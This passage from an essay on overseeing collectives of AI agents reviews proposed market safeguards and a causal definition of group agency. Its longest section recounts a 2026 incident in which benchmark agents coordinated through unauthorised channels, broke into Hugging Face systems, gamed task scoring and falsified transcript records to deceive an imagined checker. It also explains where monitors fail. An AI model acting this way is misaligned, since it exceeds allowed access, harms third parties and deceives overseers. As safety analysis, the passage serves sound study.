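| Market design | Limit the harm that dealings between agents can do | Controlled access to the outside world, automatic halts, an identity for each agent that leads to a legal owner |
| Baseline safety | Admit only agents that meet a minimum standard | Resistance to manipulation, reliable shutdown |
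| Monitoring and oversight | Notice new kinds of failure | Continuous measurement of risk, trained human overseers |
| Regulation | Make somebody answerable | Liability, insurance, international standards |

Some of these measures work through prices. An agent that fills a shared database with text that is 95% redundant would pay a high fee, like a pollution tax, because it makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone else. An agent taking on a risky job would have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent overseer found malice or negligence.

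Tomašev and colleagues support these safeguards mostly with analogies from finance, economics and computer security. They say finding the right design would require prototypes, starting with narrow uses. They also note that a market is useful only if its agents can affect the outside world, but that any connection that lets them do so can also be used for harm. They add that people who must approve important actions may face more requests than they can read, and that customers may choose a less careful agent if safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive.

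Like the votes in MAKER, the four layers are much more reliable together only if they fail for different reasons. If all four rely on the same log, for example, an agent that alters the log might get past them all.

Tomašev and colleagues still think a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate what passes between agents more easily than what happens inside one opaque model. This is close to Ought's view, and their argument depends on people being able to see and understand what the agents exchange.

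### When a group counts as one agent

An overseer may also want to know whether a group has goals of its own. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) call a collective a group agent if treating its joint behaviour as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts that behaviour. Under this definition, the members may have different goals, no leader and no idea that they belong to a group.

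Watching the group isn't enough, because several goals can explain the same behaviour. An observer who allows a goal that no action can affect can "explain" any behaviour at all. So Jørgensen and colleagues ask what happens when somebody intervenes, for example by changing what some of the members want. They compare a detailed model, which includes every member, with a simple one that treats the group as a single agent. The two must agree:

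$$P\big(\tau(V)\mid \text{intervention } y\big)=P\big(V^*\mid \text{intervention } \omega(y)\big).$$

Here $V$ stands for everything that happens in the detailed model and $V^*$ for what happens in the simple one. The rule $\tau$ translates the members' actions into the group's action, and $\omega$ translates a change to the members into a change to the group. The equation must hold for every change that $\omega$ can translate.

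A simple case is a pair of programs called an actor and a critic. The critic's only goal is to predict the reward for each action accurately, and the actor's only goal is to choose the action with the highest prediction. If action A has a reward of 3 and action B has a reward of 5, the actor chooses B. If the reward for A then changes to 7, the critic revises its prediction and the actor switches to A. Neither program has the goal of getting the largest reward, but anyone who treats the pair as one agent with that goal will predict both choices.

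Their other example has five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who vote on how much their own country may pollute. To treat country $c$ as a single agent, Jørgensen and colleagues give it the utility

$$U_c=A_cq_c-B_cq_c^2-D_cQ^2,$$

where $q_c$ is the country's own pollution, $Q$ is the world total, and the other letters are constants. Pollution at home brings some benefit at first, while the total harms everyone. Each country does best where a little more pollution would neither help nor hurt it:

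$$A_c-2B_cq_c-2D_cQ=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q_c=\frac{A_c}{2B_c}-\frac{D_c}{B_c}Q.$$

If there are two countries, each with $A=12$, $B=1$ and $D=\tfrac12$, each pollutes 3 units, for a total of 6. If a campaign in the first country makes its citizens value the benefits less, so that its $A$ falls to 8, the first country pollutes 1.5 units and the second 3.5. The second country pollutes more, although its citizens' preferences haven't changed, because extra pollution does it less harm when the total is lower. If the countries are group agents, real votes should move in the same way.

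Jørgensen and colleagues tested this by changing the simulated citizens' preferences many times and comparing the simple model's predictions with a forecast that the changes would have no effect. When each country used the median of its citizens' votes, treating countries as agents reduced the error by 88.6%. Under a voting system that makes citizens pay for the effect of their votes on others, it reduced the error by 95.0%. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for the whole country, treating countries as agents increased the error by 9.3%. So whether citizens make up a group agent can depend on the voting rule. The result for the randomly chosen citizen is less clear, because random outcomes also make it harder to learn the translation $\omega$.

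They describe this example as a proof of concept, and it gives little evidence of how often AI agents will form group agents. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a group can't be an agent in any interesting sense unless at least one member would change its policy in response to changes in the others. An inspector can look for such responses, but she needs to change the members or their surroundings and watch what happens, which is easier in a simulation than in a working market. A group can also be dangerous without being an agent, since individually harmless outputs can be harmful in combination.

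### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large collective formed at OpenAI without anybody planning it. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, but some communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

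Much of what outsiders know comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it noted every removal that was important to the report's conclusions.

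The trouble began with tasks that had no permitted solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks accidentally lack one. On July 8 an agent with one of these tasks noticed that other agents were using the same internal store of software packages and found a way to leave a request for ideas there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

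An agent passed a task by handing in a secret code. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the codes without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check a record of each agent's work to see how it got its code. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have just handed in their codes. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to pass this imagined check by deception, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Copies of one model are likely to misread a paper in the same way, so having 1,200 of them may have done little to correct the mistake.

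### How the agents shared the work

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, and therefore more time. The founder sent it a compressed file of notes, and the new agent became the main organiser. It reasoned, in METR's partly paraphrased quotation, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything." It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work to other agents. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the organiser.

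The agents also developed rules. One agent could own a shared file, and others could ask for a delay or veto a change. In one case an important file disappeared while its owner was silent. Another agent announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file, and the owner thanked it on returning. The rules didn't always work. One agent proposed a risky step and went ahead after giving the others about 40 seconds to object. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. The agents probably knew such methods from their training data, but nobody had told them to use any here.

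METR thinks the board reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some experiments risked ending the run of the agent that tried them, and a single agent can't learn anything from an experiment that ends it. The organiser had other agents recruit volunteers with little budget left, sometimes under considerable pressure. A few agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had stopped.

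This is a real advantage of having many members, but METR didn't compare the board with agents that had the same budget and worked separately. It also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents didn't need a general way to deceive the scorer, and they never found one during the period METR studied.

### Was there a plan?

Anyone who had read the organiser's reasoning and assignments could have understood its aims. It had set out to make a forbidden success look legitimate and to erase the evidence of how an agent had really got its code. Its assignments divided this work into projects.

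The attack on Hugging Face developed less deliberately. The founder had come across a restricted dataset there and asked the board whether anyone had login details. The next day another agent found some that people had left exposed online. On the morning of July 11 that agent extracted data from a Hugging Face server, and others soon did the same. Hundreds of agents left their projects to join in. That afternoon another agent gained deeper access and became one of the main coordinators, while the founder played only a small part.

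METR had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 hoped to learn about the scorer or reach it, and 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. METR didn't check these classifications closely. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and joined hoping to find something useful. So no agent seems to have had the whole plan from the start, and much of it didn't exist until an agent made the next discovery.

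Even so, unlike the clerks in the benefits office, who can't see what their rules do together, many of the members wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched all the transcripts it had collected and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Members of the board did sometimes restrain one another. When one agent asked whether it could email a dataset's owner through an account the agents had broken into, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first complied.

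The incident is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's worry about members who can't see the consequences of their work, because anyone who had read almost any participant's reasoning at the time would have seen that something was badly wrong. It is better evidence that agents will join in when they see others doing something they recognise as wrong.

### The warnings and the records

OpenAI had seen signs of this before July. In May agents began leaving notes for one another in the software store during training, and an internal team saw some of this activity late that month. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 4 heavy use by agents caused an outage, and OpenAI replaced the store, which erased the board. It restarted the tests on July 7, and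 the agents had built a new board by the next day. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders didn't realise how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs or failed to act on them.

OpenAI discloses that the research model had also been in training while the earlier board existed. If messages from other agents helped it finish tasks, training may have rewarded it for looking for them. That would be the kind of optimisation pressure that Christiano blamed for unalignment. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

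Afterwards, METR had good records to work from: 1.2 million entries from the main board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Many transcripts were several million tokens long. Even at a million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or 32 working years, to read them all. METR instead used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed large trees of sub-agents. This cost about $400,000 in credits.

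So the investigators also relied on a collective whose work they couldn't fully check. One of their AI agents missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Some described bad behaviour too charitably because they adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that copies of it had lied in their analysis, though METR found no case of this.

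### Where an overseer can look

An overseer can examine the members, the messages between them, the shared records or the final effects. Each of these would miss something.

| Where to look | What it can reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Members | What each one knows, wants and intends | Harm that results only from the combination, and reasons that a member doesn't write down |
| Messages | Who organises whom, and what they ask for | Channels nobody knows about, and meanings that only the members share |
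| Shared records | How the work developed over several days | Anything that members altered, lost or never recorded |
| Final effects | Whether something has gone wrong | Plans that haven't yet had any effect, and often who was responsible |

Testing one agent at a time wouldn't have shown what hundreds of them would do after finding one another. The transcripts show that reading the members' reasoning would have been much more useful. That method works less well on a collective like the benefits office, whose members have innocent reasons for everything they do.

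An overseer who has all the messages may still find them hard to understand. METR noticed that agents often made sense of messages that seemed to contain far too little context. METR suggests that copies of a model working on similar tasks already share so much that they don't need to spell things out. Hand-off notes that are efficient for members can therefore be obscure to everyone else. An overseer can still count messages without understanding them, and in July a count would have been enough, because there should have been none. A count would reveal much less about a project such as the Bun port, whose instances were supposed to pass work to one another.

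The agents believed that somebody would check how they had reached their answers, so they tried to fake the evidence, which is a warning for Ought's approach. At least 15% of the organiser's assignments concerned this. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions or results that an agent had deliberately falsified, although every case METR found was a small and obvious test. METR found no agent that had succeeded in changing what was already in its transcript. Supervising steps could still work, provided that something outside the members' control keeps the record. Ought's experiments met that condition, since a separate program passed questions and answers between people.

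Final effects prompted OpenAI to act. The outage on July 4 led to a proper investigation, which the earlier alarm had not. But effects can appear late, or in somebody else's systems. Hugging Face cut off the agents on July 13, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until July 19.

Tomašev and colleagues propose safeguards that include barriers between agents and automatic halts. An effective barrier would have prevented the collective at OpenAI from forming, and an automatic halt could have stopped it within hours. OpenAI didn't have the full system in place, so the incident shows why such safeguards might be necessary but not whether they would work. Tomašev and colleagues also want each agent to have an identity that nobody can forge, so that people can hold its owner responsible. Such identities could also help a harmful group by showing its members whose instructions to trust, which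 is the purpose for which the agents at OpenAI adopted signatures.

It remains unclear whether the agents on the board formed a group agent as Jørgensen and colleagues define one. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents suddenly stopped, in what amounted to an accidental intervention. By early that morning, none of the 11 agents that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators was still running. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. This drop doesn't show how far the other agents depended on the coordinators, because many ordinary members stopped too. Those still running also had less reason to continue, since the attack had found little of use about the scorer.

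A better test would have been to convince the agents that nobody would check how they got their codes. A group whose goal was to pass the tasks should then have handed in the codes and stopped. If it had kept attacking Hugging Face, that would have shown it had some other goal. METR couldn't try this on the model that did most of the work, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.
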